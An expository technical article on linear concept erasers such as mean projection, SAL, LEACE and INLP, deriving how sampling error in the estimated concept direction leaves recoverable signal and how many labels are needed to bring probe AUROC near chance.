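# Estimation error in the concept subspace removed by linear erasers

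## Linear erasers and the difference between fitting data and new data

At a given layer, a neural network represents each input as a vector of d numbers. This representation usually carries more information than the task requires. A language model that encodes a short biography tends to encode its subject's gender as well, and a speech model encodes who is speaking. A labelled property like these is called a concept. A linear eraser is a linear or affine map that deletes a concept from every representation by removing the directions that encode it. Researchers fit the map once, on labelled examples, and then apply it to everything the network encodes. They use erasers for fairness (a classifier that screens CVs should not use gender), for interpretability (removing a concept to see what the model can no longer do) and, more recently, for privacy. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and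 colleagues (2026) consider hospitals that share representations of chest X-rays instead of the images and want to hide whether a patient had a chest tube.

The directions are estimated from a finite sample, though, so they are slightly wrong, and part of the concept remains in examples outside the sample. The size of that part depends on the number of examples, d, the class balance, and how strongly the network encodes the concept.

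### What an eraser has to remove

Take a binary concept, with a label Z that equals 1 for positive examples and 0 for the rest, and let p be the share of positives. Write μ₁ and μ₀ for the average representations of the two classes. The vector between them, δ = μ₁ − μ₀, is the mean difference. The cross-covariance is the matrix of covariances between the coordinates of the representation X and the labels. With one 0/1 label it is a single column, and a line of algebra ties it to the mean difference:

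Cov(X, Z) = pμ₁ − p(pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀) = p(1 − p)δ

Both vectors point the same way, so for a binary concept it makes no difference which of them an eraser uses.

Linear erasers usually aim for linear guardedness, which means that, for every convex loss, no linear predictor of the label has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor. Nora Belrose and colleagues proved in *LEACE* (2023) that this holds exactly when the class means are equal. By Jensen's inequality, a linear predictor's average loss within a class is at least its loss at the class mean, so if all classes share one mean, the predictor does no better than the constant it outputs there. For the converse, they use cross-entropy, the loss used in logistic regression. If a constant predictor is optimal, the gradient of the expected loss with respect to the weights must be zero there, so the class means must be equal.

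An affine map r(x) = Px + b therefore guards the concept if and only if P maps the cross-covariance to zero. In the binary case this means Pδ = 0, so the removed subspace (the kernel of P, or the set of directions it maps to zero) must contain the mean difference δ. Guardedness places no other constraint on P, which is why several erasers exist.

### Four erasers

Mean projection is the simplest. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, scale the mean difference to a unit vector w and subtract each representation's component along it:

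x ↦ x − (x·w)w

The method estimates two class averages and nothing else.

Spectral attribute removal (SAL), which Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, introduced, also covers concepts with many classes. It starts from centred data and computes the empirical cross-covariance Ω = (1/n) Σ xᵢzᵢᵀ from n labelled examples. A singular value decomposition of Ω then ranks directions in representation space by how strongly they covary with the labels. SAL drops the top k of them:

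x ↦ (I − UₖUₖᵀ)x

where the columns of Uₖ are the first k left singular vectors. The estimated quantity is Ω; the user chooses k, and the guarantee needs k to equal the rank of the cross-covariance. For a binary concept with a single label column, SAL and mean projection are the same map.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) adds a whitening step, a rescaling that gives the data unit variance in every direction:

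r(x) = x − W⁺ΠW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall mean, W is the inverse square root of the total covariance of X, W⁺ undoes W, and Π is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened cross-covariance. From right to left, the formula centres the representation, whitens it, picks out the part that covaries with the concept, reverses the whitening and subtracts the result. This map changes the representations least in mean square among all affine maps that guard the concept. But it requires more estimates, namely the overall mean, the cross-covariance and a full d × d covariance matrix. With d = 768, a common size, the covariance matrix has 768 × 769 / 2 = 295,296 distinct entries, compared with 768 for the mean difference.

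LEACE removes the same subspace as the other two methods. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) point out in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that LEACE and SAL are projections with the same kernel, the span of the cross-covariance, and differ only in the subspace they project onto. They also prove that two projections with the same kernel lead to identical predictions when a linear classifier is retrained on their outputs without regularization, because an invertible linear map connects the two outputs. A given error in the removed subspace therefore has the same effect on such a classifier under all three methods.

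Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) is older and works differently. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, train a linear classifier to predict the concept, project the data onto the nullspace of its weights, train another classifier on the result, and continue until no classifier succeeds. The eraser is the product of the projections:

P = P_N(wₘ) ⋯ P_N(w₂) P_N(w₁)

where P_N(wᵢ) projects onto the directions orthogonal to the i-th weight vector. What INLP estimates is classifier weights, round after round; no step computes a mean difference. On GloVe word vectors, 35 rounds took the accuracy of a linear gender classifier from 100% to 49.3%. Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the experiments and needed one mean projection where INLP needs 10 to 15 rounds.

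### Why the guarantee stops at the fitting data

Hats mark quantities estimated from the sample, so δ̂ is the estimated mean difference and P̂ is the fitted eraser. The n labelled examples used for these estimates are the fitting data. The class averages in the fitting data differ by exactly δ̂, and mean projection, SAL and LEACE all make P̂δ̂ = 0. After erasure these averages are therefore exactly equal, and the theorem applies to the sample as though it were the whole population.

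New data have the true mean difference δ, and the eraser maps it to

P̂δ = P̂(δ − δ̂)

since P̂δ̂ = 0. What survives is the estimation error itself, apart from whatever part of the error the eraser also deletes. Guardedness therefore holds on the fitting sample "but not automatically on unseen data", as He and colleagues put it.

The standard test of an eraser is a probe, a classifier trained on erased representations to recover the concept. Because erasure is exact on the fitting data, a probe trained to its optimum on that data with a strictly convex loss has zero weights and gives a constant score. A constant score performs at chance on any data, so the eraser passes the test however badly it generalizes. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, avoid this with three disjoint sets: one to fit the eraser, one to train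 the probe, and one to score it. They note that earlier work on erasure often used the same examples to fit the eraser and train the probe. With separate sets, LEACE left substantial phone and speaker information in the representations of HuBERT, a speech model.

A small calculation in two dimensions gives a feel for the size of the effect. Let the true mean difference have length 1 and lie along the first axis, δ = (1, 0), and suppose the estimate points 20 degrees away, along u = (cos 20°, sin 20°) = (0.940, 0.342). Mean projection removes u. The true difference has a component of 0.940 along u, so what remains is

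(1, 0) − 0.940 × (0.940, 0.342) = (0.117, −0.321)

The length of this vector is √(0.117² + 0.321²) ≈ 0.342, which is sin 20°, so about a third of the mean difference remains. As the angle grows from zero, the sine rises steeply while the cosine stays close to one, so an eraser can be nearly aligned with the right direction and still leave much of the difference in place.

### Measuring the tilt and the signal it leaves

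The tilt between two lines is described by the angle between them. When a concept takes up several directions, the tilt is described by a set of principal angles. If the columns of U and V are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of these angles. *Nonlinear compressive reduced basis approximation* (2026) states that the angles depend only on the subspaces, not on the chosen bases, and that the largest angle can be used as a distance. *Anchor PCA* (2026) shows that the difference between the two projection matrices has a norm equal to the sine of the largest angle. When an eraser removes a tilted subspace of the same dimension as the true concept subspace, that sine is also the largest fraction of any vector's length in the true subspace that can remain.

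Angles do depend on the coordinates. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, show that an invertible change of coordinates, which leaves every linear prediction intact, can still change what an ordinary projection removes. A tilt of 20 degrees means little until one fixes the scale of each axis. The natural choice is whitened coordinates, in which the covariance within each class is the identity, so that a unit step in any direction is one standard deviation of ordinary variation. The length of the mean difference in these coordinates is the separation,

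D = √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

with Σ the within-class covariance. Statisticians know it as the Mahalanobis distance between the class means, and it serves as a measure of concept strength.

LEACE whitens by the total covariance instead, which includes the spread between the classes. For balanced classes, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) derives that the total covariance equals the within-class covariance plus ¼δδᵀ. Total whitening therefore differs from within-class whitening only in that it shrinks the data along the mean difference. This matters for measuring a concept's strength, because the length of the whitened mean difference becomes D/√(1 + D²/4), which never exceeds 2, while D has no upper limit.

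The two-dimensional example extends to any dimension d in whitened coordinates. All projections with the same kernel are equivalent for a retrained linear reader, so it is enough to consider the orthogonal projection, which leaves unit variance in each remaining direction. The remaining separation is then D′ = D sin θ, where θ is the angle between the true and estimated mean differences.

To turn a separation into something a probe can report, researchers mostly use AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 whatever the class balance. Suppose both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, and score every example by w·x. The score of a random positive minus that of a random negative is again Gaussian, with mean w·δ and variance 2wᵀΣw, so the AUROC of this score is Φ(w·δ / √(2wᵀΣw)), where Φ is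 the standard normal distribution function. The best weights are w = Σ⁻¹δ, and they give

AUROC = Φ(D/√2)

*Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) proves that no score of any kind, linear or otherwise, does better in this setting.

A separation of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, a separation of 2 to 0.92 and a separation of 3 to 0.98. Take D = 2 and the 20-degree tilt from before. The leftover separation is 2 × 0.342 = 0.684, and Φ(0.684/1.414) = Φ(0.484) ≈ 0.69. An eraser that removed 88% of the squared mean difference would bring the best possible AUROC down from 0.92 to 0.69, which is well above chance. (These figures follow from the formula; they are not measurements.)

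Outside the Gaussian case, guardedness does not guarantee an AUROC of 0.5. He and colleagues warn that a linear score can still be informative under AUROC when the class means are equal, because AUROC measures ranking rather than expected convex loss. For example, suppose every negative example scores 0, while positives score 1 with probability 0.9 and −9 otherwise. Both classes have a mean score of 0, yet a random positive outranks a random negative with probability 0.9. Real representations are seldom this lopsided, but an AUROC slightly above 0.5 does not necessarily mean that the class means differ.

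### Three reasons a probe can beat chance

Sampling error in the removed subspace is easy to confuse with other failures that also leave label signal after erasure. Jin and colleagues describe a case that isolates it, in which the label is the sign of one Gaussian coordinate and an invertible matrix mixes that coordinate with independent noise. By construction, the concept needs only one direction, and removing that direction makes everything else independent of the label. If an eraser built from a sample mean difference still leaves readable signal in such data, the signal comes from the finite sample, since there is no second concept direction. More fitting data shrink this signal towards zero.

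More data do not fix an eraser built on the wrong direction. The error usually comes from using classifier weights, which generally differ from the mean difference when coordinates are correlated. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) found that a trained probe put weight on other features even in the setup most favourable to learning only the concept's own. Jin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for probes fitted to the population itself. Shearing the coordinates raises the number of rounds that an INLP-style procedure needs from one to two, although the concept still has only one direction.

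The remaining possibility is that the eraser worked on the fitting distribution but the test measures something else. A nonlinear probe can use differences in the shapes of the class distributions even when the class means are equal. After INLP had reduced the linear classifier's accuracy to 49.3%, a small neural network still recovered gender from the word vectors with 85.0% accuracy, and *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) reports over 99% for a kernel classifier after linear erasure. New data may also come from a different population. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of biographies in which gender is guarded over the whole dataset but recoverable among the nurses alone. In their HuBERT experiment, Naowarat and colleagues fitted the eraser to 40 speakers and tested it on 40 others. More data from the first 40 would have given a better estimate of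 the directions that separate their voices, but not necessarily of the directions that separate the other 40.

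## How a noisy estimate of one concept direction leaves signal behind

The signal that sampling error leaves behind can be predicted from the dimension d, the number of labelled examples n, the share of positives p and the separation D. The calculation below assumes a binary concept in whitened coordinates, with unit variance within each class. Whitening only simplifies the algebra, since mean projection, SAL and LEACE remove the same line whatever coordinates it is written in. The general formula comes from this derivation, not from a published theorem, though He and colleagues published a special case.

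### The noise in the estimated mean difference

Of the n examples, np are positive and n(1 − p) are negative. The average of k independent draws with unit variance has variance 1/k in each coordinate. The two class averages use different examples, so their errors are independent and their variances add:

1/(np) + 1/(n(1 − p)) = 1/(np(1 − p))

The estimate is therefore δ̂ = δ + ξ, where ξ is a noise vector whose d coordinates each have mean zero and this variance. With 1,000 balanced examples, the variance is 0.004, which is a standard deviation of 0.063. Each error is small, but in 1,024 dimensions their squares add up to about 4.1. The noise vector therefore has a length of about 2.0, comparable to a concept separation of 2 or 3.

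### From noise to an angle

Split ξ into a part along the true mean difference and a part across it. The part along δ only makes the estimate longer or shorter, and an eraser removes the whole line whatever the length of the vector that defines it. The part across δ tilts the line. It has d − 1 coordinates, so its expected squared length, the sampling noise, is

τ² = (d − 1)/(np(1 − p))

In high dimension almost all the noise is perpendicular to δ. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) cites the result that the squared cosine of the angle between two random directions averages 1/d, and that the angle typically deviates from a right angle by about 1/√d. With d = 1,024 that deviation is 1/32 of a radian, or less than two degrees. The length of the noise is also predictable. *Principal component error in high-dimensional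 factor models* (2026) attributes this to concentration of measure, which makes independent noise vectors in high dimension nearly orthogonal and, after scaling, nearly equal in length. For Gaussian noise, the squared length of the component perpendicular to δ has a relative standard deviation of √(2/(d − 1)), about 4% here. So one can replace the random length with τ and ignore the component along δ.

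What remains is a right triangle. One leg is the true mean difference, with length D. The other is the noise, with length τ, and the estimate is the hypotenuse. The angle between the true and estimated directions satisfies

tan θ ≈ τ/D and sin²θ ≈ τ²/(D² + τ²)

The leftover separation is D′ = D sin θ, as the two-dimensional example showed. Squaring it and inserting the sine gives

D′² ≈ D²τ²/(D² + τ²)

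or, taking reciprocals,

1/D′² ≈ 1/D² + 1/τ²

D² and τ² combine into D′² in the same way as two resistors in parallel. The result is always below the smaller input and never below half of it, so D′ is between 71% and 100% of the smaller of D and τ. The smaller value is good enough for a quick estimate.

The approximation holds only for large d. In two dimensions, just one coordinate of the noise is perpendicular to δ, and it is often close to zero, so the angle varies widely between samples.

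The formula also assumes that both classes have the same covariance. Violating this assumption does no harm when the classes are balanced, because the noise then depends only on the average of the two covariances. When one class is rare, its mean is estimated with much more noise, so its covariance dominates. If the rare class has twice the variance of the common one, τ² nearly doubles.

### Strong and weak concepts

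With 768 dimensions and 1,000 balanced examples, τ² = 4 × 767/1,000 = 3.07 and τ = 1.75. The formula predicts the following for concepts of different strength. The AUROC values assume Gaussian classes and a probe with unlimited training data.

| Separation D | AUROC before erasure | Angle θ | Leftover D′ | AUROC after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 74° | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| 1.75 | 0.89 | 45° | 1.24 | 0.81 |
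| 4 | 0.998 | 24° | 1.60 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 12° | 1.71 | 0.89 |

Doubling the separation from 4 to 8 halves the angle, yet the leftover separation goes up slightly. When D is much larger than τ, the term 1/D² drops out and D′² ≈ τ². The eraser estimates a strong concept's direction more accurately, but each degree of error leaves more signal behind, and the two effects cancel. The estimation error is what survives erasure, and it does not depend on how strong the concept is. A small angle between the removed direction and the true one is therefore poor evidence that an eraser works, since it may only mean that the concept was easy to find.

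When D is much smaller than τ, the estimate is mostly noise and D′ ≈ D. For the concept with D = 0.5, the eraser removes only 7.5% of the squared mean difference. If the estimate is entirely noise, the eraser removes a random direction, which contains on average 1/d of the squared mean difference. Little signal remains after erasure only because D was already small.

The crossover comes at D = τ. There the angle is 45 degrees and the eraser removes half of the squared mean difference.

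He and colleagues derive the strong-concept case in an appendix to their paper on shared medical images, as an order-of-magnitude argument. They start from the same noise variance per coordinate. When the true mean difference is long compared with the noise, the squared length of what remains of it after erasure is about (d − 1)/(np(1 − p)), whatever the strength of the concept. For Gaussian classes, a linear score that points along the remainder would reach

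AUROC = Φ(√((d − 1)/(2np(1 − p))))

The expression on the right, Φ(τ/√2), is the general formula without the 1/D² term. Since D′ is smaller than τ for every finite D, this value is always too high. The excess is small for a strong concept, but for the concept with D = 0.5 the reference value is 0.89, which is impossible because no probe could do better than 0.64 even before erasure.

He and colleagues have another reason to treat their value as only a rough upper reference. An attacker does not know the leftover direction and must estimate it from its own data. In their chest X-ray data, one eraser estimates a separate direction for patients without a collapsed lung, and only about 100 of these patients' fitting images showed a chest tube. With so few positives in 768 dimensions, τ² is at least 767/100 ≈ 7.7, which gives a reference value of about 0.97. The logistic regression they trained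 as an attacker reached 0.651 in this group, with about a quarter as much data as the eraser. The formula describes the signal available in the erased representations, and a probe with few examples may find only a small part of it.

### Dimension, sample size and class balance

For a strong concept D′ ≈ τ, so the effect of each quantity can be read off the definition of τ².

The leftover separation grows with the square root of d. With the same number of labels, an eraser leaves √(4,095/767) ≈ 2.3 times as much separation in 4,096-dimensional representations as in 768-dimensional ones. Each extra dimension adds a coordinate of noise but doesn't change D unless it also carries the concept. Directions in which the representations barely vary count as much as the others, because a linear probe with unlimited data can scale them up and use them. If the representations don't vary at all in some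 directions, d counts only the directions in which they do.

The leftover separation falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of independent labeled examples, so halving it takes four times as many. Ten frames from one recording share much of their noise, so they count as fewer independent examples than ten frames from ten recordings.

τ² depends on class balance through the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 for balanced classes, 11.1 when 10% of examples are positive and 101 when 1% are. For a rare concept, τ² is close to d divided by the number of positives. Adding negatives to a balanced sample can cut τ² by at most half, because the error in the positive average remains.

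For a weak concept, these quantities make little difference until τ falls to about D. With D = 0.5, 768 dimensions and balanced classes, τ reaches D at n = 4 × 767/0.25, or about 12,300 labels. The eraser needs that many labels to remove half of the squared mean difference.

### A worked example in 1,024 dimensions

One version of the simulation by Jin and colleagues has 1,024 independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and the label is again the sign of the first. This makes the separation easy to compute. The positive half of a standard Gaussian has mean √(2/π) = 0.798, so the class means differ by 1.596. The variance of the first coordinate within each class is 1 − 2/π = 0.363. Hence

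D² = (8/π)/(1 − 2/π) ≈ 7.0

and D ≈ 2.65. With balanced fitting samples, τ² = 4 × 1,023/n = 4,092/n.

For n = 1,000, τ² is 4.09 and sin²θ is 4.09/(7.01 + 4.09) = 0.369, so the angle is about 37 degrees. The leftover separation is √(7.01 × 0.369) = 1.61, and the AUROC open to a probe with unlimited data is Φ(1.61/√2) ≈ 0.87. The same steps for other sample sizes give:

| Labels n | τ² | Angle θ | Share of squared mean difference removed | Leftover D′ | AUROC, Φ(D′/√2) | Strong-concept limit, Φ(τ/√2) |
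|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40.9 | 67.5° | 15% | 2.45 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 4.09 | 37° | 63% | 1.61 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2,000 | 2.05 | 28° | 77% | 1.26 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| 4,000 | 1.02 | 21° | 87% | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 8,000 | 0.51 | 15° | 93% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

At 8,000 labels, nearly eight per dimension, the eraser removes 93% of the squared mean difference and still leaves an AUROC of 0.69. The strong-concept limit is useless at n = 100, where the noise is more than twice as long as the mean difference, and accurate from about 4,000 labels on. (These are calculated values; the AUROC that Jin and colleagues measured in this set-up fell from 0.881 to 0.572 over the same range, with a probe trained on 2,000 examples.)

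The classes in this simulation are halves of a Gaussian, not Gaussians, so the formula Φ(D′/√2) is only approximate. Here an exact answer is available as a check. The best score that survives erasure is itself Gaussian over the whole population, and its squared correlation with the first coordinate is

ρ² = τ²/(8/π + τ²)

The standard formula for the probability that three correlated Gaussian variables are all positive then gives

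AUROC = 1/2 + (2/π) arcsin(ρ/√2)

For the five sample sizes this comes to 0.98, 0.87, 0.81, 0.75 and 0.69. Only the value at n = 100 changes, because there the eraser has barely altered the first coordinate and the sharp boundary between the classes is still visible. With more labels, the remaining score includes more of the Gaussian coordinates unrelated to the label, and the shape of the classes along the first axis stops mattering.

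### How many labels a target requires

The formula can also run backwards. Solving it for n gives

n ≈ (d − 1)/(p(1 − p)) × (1/D′² − 1/D²)

To hold the AUROC at a target A, the leftover separation D′ must be √2 Φ⁻¹(A). For a target of 0.55, Φ⁻¹(0.55) = 0.1257, so D′ = 0.178 and 1/D′² = 31.7. The table omits the 1/D² term because it is small by comparison. It is 0.14 for the simulated concept above and 1 for a concept with D = 1, where including it would lower the required n by only 3%. In 768 dimensions with balanced classes, this target requires n ≈ 767 × 4 × 31.7 ≈ 97,000.

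| Dimension d | AUROC 0.60, balanced | AUROC 0.55, balanced | AUROC 0.55, 10% positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 24,000 | 97,000 | 270,000 |
| 1,024 | 32,000 | 130,000 | 360,000 |
| 4,096 | 128,000 | 520,000 | 1,440,000 |

These label counts are large for a method that estimates a single direction. They grow quickly as the target AUROC approaches chance, because near 0.5 the excess AUROC is proportional to D′, which falls only as 1/√n. Lowering the target from 0.60 to 0.55 takes four times as many labels, and lowering it from 0.55 to 0.51 would multiply the count by another 25, to about 2.4 million in 768 dimensions.

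With 10% positives, the total number of examples needed is 0.25/0.09 ≈ 2.8 times as large as with a balanced sample. But the number of positives needed falls from about 48,600 to 27,000 in 768 dimensions, because the many negatives make the estimate of their average almost exact. When positives are scarce and negatives are easy to get, it is therefore better to keep the extra negatives than to discard them to balance the sample.

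The face photographs that He and colleagues used allow a rough comparison of the formula with real data. Their split leaves about 93,000 images for fitting each eraser, in 768 dimensions. The formula gives an AUROC of 0.55 for a balanced attribute and 0.58 for one with 10% positives. On new photographs, their linear attackers averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the encoder. The formula gives the right order of magnitude, but the close match is partly luck, because many of the attributes are unbalanced, which raises the calculated value, while attackers with limited data fall short of it.

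### The variance of concept activation vectors

Interpretability researchers have studied the same noise in concept activation vectors, which they use to test whether a network's prediction is sensitive to a concept. A concept activation vector is the direction that a linear classifier finds between examples of the concept, such as striped textures, and randomly chosen examples. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) derives one variant from a regression on the label. This variant is the difference of means, so removing it is mean projection.

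Because the examples are sampled randomly, the vector is also random. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, derive its mean and covariance from the distributions of the two classes. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, prove that the sum of the variances of its coordinates falls as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples.

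Their main theorem concerns logistic regression with a squared penalty on the weights. It keeps the concept examples fixed and lets only N go to infinity, because concept examples are expensive to label and random ones are nearly free. If β_N is the fitted vector and β_∞ its limit, then √N(β_N − β_∞) approaches a Gaussian with mean zero and a fixed covariance. The theorem needs four assumptions:

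- The random examples surround the average of the concept examples, so that some of them lie beyond it in every direction.
- The intercept α_N of the regression falls at the right speed as the classes become more unequal, so that N exp(α_N) converges to a constant.
- The fitted vector converges to some limit.
- The random examples have light tails, as any bounded distribution does.

The third assumption is that the vector converges, and the theorem gives the rate. Under a further technical condition, the result also describes variances. The difference of means doesn't need the theorem or these assumptions, because its variability is exactly tr(Σ_z)/N for every N, where Σ_z is the covariance of the random examples and the trace tr is the sum of its diagonal entries.

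Wenkmann and Garreau computed 50 vectors from different random samples at each value of N from 10 to 300 that they tested, and repeated the procedure ten times. They covered images, tables, text, and models that combine images with text, and report that variability falls roughly as 1/N in all four. Their fitted curves, of the form a/N + b, do not all follow this pattern. For the difference of means in one layer of the image classifier ResNet-50, the constant b is practically zero, as the exact formula requires. For a classifier trained with hinge loss in the same layer, the fit is 2.12/N + 0.538. On that curve, variability drops by only about a quarter between N = 10 and N = 300, whereas under a pure 1/N law it would fall by a factor of 30.

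For an eraser, the 1/N result confirms the dependence on sample size but does not establish the dependence on dimension. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the factor in front of 1/N changes with the layer, normalization and regularization, and they advise recalibrating any numerical budget for a new model. Even for the difference of means, tr(Σ_z) depends on the scale of the coordinates and does not by itself determine how much signal an eraser leaves. The trace equals d only in coordinates where Σ_z is the identity, and the variability is then d/N, which has the same form as τ².

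Holding the concept examples fixed matters more. Variability here measures how much the vector changes when one draws new random examples but keeps the same concept examples. As N grows, the difference of means converges to the average of those particular concept examples minus the true average of the random ones. The sampling error in the concept average therefore remains however large N gets, and the variance does not include it because the error is the same in every repetition. In a separate experiment, Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of concept examples, and the vectors also became more stable as that number grew. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) treat both sets as random, which is the appropriate model for an eraser, and again obtain a variance of order 1/N, where N now counts both classes.

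Wenkmann and Garreau mention that a concept in Broden, a widely used image collection, has about 50 examples on average. In 768 whitened dimensions, 50 positives and an unlimited number of negatives give τ² = 767/50 ≈ 15.3. A concept with D² = 7, which a linear probe can read with an AUROC of 0.97, would keep a separation of √(7 × 15.3/22.3) ≈ 2.2 after erasure. The estimated direction would be the same in every repetition, and the AUROC would still be 0.94.

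## What covariance estimation changes and what it does not

Mean projection estimates only the mean difference, while LEACE also estimates the much larger covariance matrix. Even with only a few thousand examples, this doesn't make LEACE leave more of the concept behind than mean projection does, because errors in the covariance estimate can't change the line that LEACE removes.

### Why the removed subspace stays the same

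Let S be the covariance estimate, whatever its quality, and measure x from the overall mean. For a binary concept, the whitened cross-covariance points along S^(−1/2)δ̂. Writing out the projection onto this vector and undoing the whitening turns the LEACE formula into

r(x) = x − δ̂ × (δ̂ᵀS⁻¹x)/(δ̂ᵀS⁻¹δ̂)

The eraser subtracts some multiple of the same vector δ̂ from every representation. The covariance appears only in the fraction, which sets the size of the multiple. When S is the identity matrix, the formula is mean projection, up to a constant shift.

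Setting x = δ̂ makes the fraction equal to 1 and the output zero, and the output is zero only if x is a multiple of δ̂. The removed subspace is therefore the line through δ̂ for every invertible S, even a very inaccurate one. The same argument works for several classes. If P̂x = 0, the whitened x lies in the span of the whitened cross-covariance, so x lies in the span of the cross-covariance. SAL at full rank also removes that span.

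With fewer examples than dimensions, the sample covariance has no inverse, so LEACE uses a pseudoinverse. The result still holds because δ̂ is a linear combination of the centred examples and therefore lies in the column space of the sample covariance. The result fails if the software discards directions of small but nonzero variance before inverting. The eraser then removes only the part of δ̂ in the retained directions, and the rest remains even in the fitting data.

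The formula also shows why a retrained linear probe without regularisation does equally well after each of these methods, as Holsteg and colleagues proved. The probe computes a score v·r(x). Since r(x) differs from x by a multiple of δ̂, any weights v orthogonal to δ̂ give exactly v·x. Other weights add no new scores, because r sends δ̂ to zero, so v·r(x) is still a linear function of x with weights orthogonal to δ̂. The same scores are therefore available to the probe after mean projection, SAL or LEACE, namely all w·x with w·δ̂ = 0.

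### The exact leftover separation

This set of scores also gives a direct proof of the formula D′ = D sin θ. A score w·x separates the true class means by |w·δ|/√(wᵀΣw) standard deviations, where Σ is the true within-class covariance. In whitened coordinates, write a = Σ^(−1/2)δ for the true mean difference, b = Σ^(−1/2)δ̂ for the estimated one and v = Σ^(1/2)w for the weights. The problem is then to maximise |v·a|/‖v‖ over all v orthogonal to b. The best v is the part of a perpendicular to b, and the maximum is the length of that part:

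D′ = D sin θ, with cos θ = (a·b)/(‖a‖‖b‖)

This equation holds in any dimension and for class distributions of any shape. Only predicting θ from n and d, or converting D′ into an AUROC, requires further assumptions. Σ here is the true covariance, which determines how much signal an error in δ̂ leaves, although computing the eraser does not require it.

This equation does not hold for the angle between the raw vectors δ and δ̂. In the 1,024-dimensional simulation by Jin and colleagues, the class means lie 1.596 apart, and with 8,000 labels the noise perpendicular to the mean difference has length √0.5115 = 0.715. The Euclidean angle therefore has a tangent of 0.715/1.596 = 0.448, so it is 24 degrees. The whitened angle is 15 degrees because whitening stretches the first axis, along which each class has a standard deviation of 0.603.

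Both angles describe the same eraser, but only the whitened angle gives the correct leftover separation of 0.69 when inserted into the formula. The Euclidean angle of about 24° would give a separation of 1.08 instead of 0.69, and an AUROC of 0.78 instead of 0.69. One can also get the correct separation in the original coordinates by dividing the length of the Euclidean remainder by the within-class standard deviation along it. The remainder has length 1.596 × sin 24.1° = 0.652 and the standard deviation is 0.946, so the separation is 0.652/0.946 = 0.69.

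The two angles differ by only nine degrees here because the variances are similar. Real representations are much less even. Jin and colleagues measured features from V-JEPA2, a video model, and found that the largest variance was about 91,000 times the smallest on one dataset and 310,000 times on another. A milder case is enough to make the Euclidean angle useless. Take 768 dimensions and 10,000 balanced labels, and let one wide direction have a standard deviation of 100 while all the others have 1. The table compares a concept that lies along the wide direction with one that lies along an ordinary direction. (The figures are calculated from typical noise lengths.)

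| Direction of the concept | Length of δ | Euclidean angle | Whitened angle | Separation before | Separation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 100 | 0.3° | 29° | 1 | 0.48 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 46° | 15° | 2 | 0.53 |

In the first row, nearly half the separation survives even though the estimate looks almost perfect. The mean difference is long in absolute terms but only one standard deviation, and a probe can ignore the high-variance direction and use the small errors in the other 767 directions. In the second row, most of the Euclidean tilt comes from noise in the high-variance direction, which helps a probe little because the variation within each class is much larger.

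### Five estimators on text and speech

If the algebra is right, erasers built on the cross-covariance should tie on new data, however different their treatment of the covariance. Naowarat and colleagues provide the measurements to check this. They compared five ways of estimating a concept subspace:

- COV takes the span of the cross-covariance, as SAL does at full rank.
- LEACE uses the same cross-covariance and adds whitening.
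- Centroid principal component analysis (CPCA) takes the span of the class averages.
- Multinomial logistic regression (MLR) takes the weight vectors of a trained classifier.
- Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) takes the directions that best separate the classes relative to the variation within them. For a binary concept this is S⁻¹δ̂.

For text, they used short biographies, each labelled with one of two genders and one of 28 professions and encoded as a single vector by the language model BERT. They estimated the subspaces on the training set, trained the probes on the development set and scored them on the test set. They repeated this experiment on five BERT models fine-tuned to recognise professions and averaged the results. For speech, they used the eleventh layer of HuBERT and labels for 39 phones, the basic sounds of speech. They estimated the subspaces from five hours of recordings,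 then used recordings of other speakers to train the probes (240 minutes) and test them (100 minutes).

The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a linear probe on new data after each erasure.

| Removed subspace | Gender, BERT | Profession, BERT | Phones, HuBERT | Gender, fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1 | 74.7 | 87.8 | 96.1 |
| MLR | 98.7 | 63.8 | 85.6 | 92.7 |
| LDA | 99.0 | 63.0 | 86.0 | 94.1 |
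| CPCA | 58.2 | 29.8 | 29.6 | 66.6 |
| COV | 58.6 | 30.0 | 29.6 | 67.8 |
| LEACE | 58.6 | 30.0 | 29.6 | 68.5 |
| Majority class | 53.5 | 30.0 | 7.8 | 53.5 |

COV and LEACE have the same results to the reported decimal place in the first three columns, though LEACE estimates a 768 × 768 matrix that COV does not use. They also tie on HuBERT for speakers absent from the fitting data, and He and colleagues got near-equal results on chest X-rays from LEACE and SPLINCE, another eraser that removes the same subspace. The 0.7-point gap between COV and LEACE on fine-tuned BERT must come from how the probes were trained, since both erasers leave the same set of scores available.

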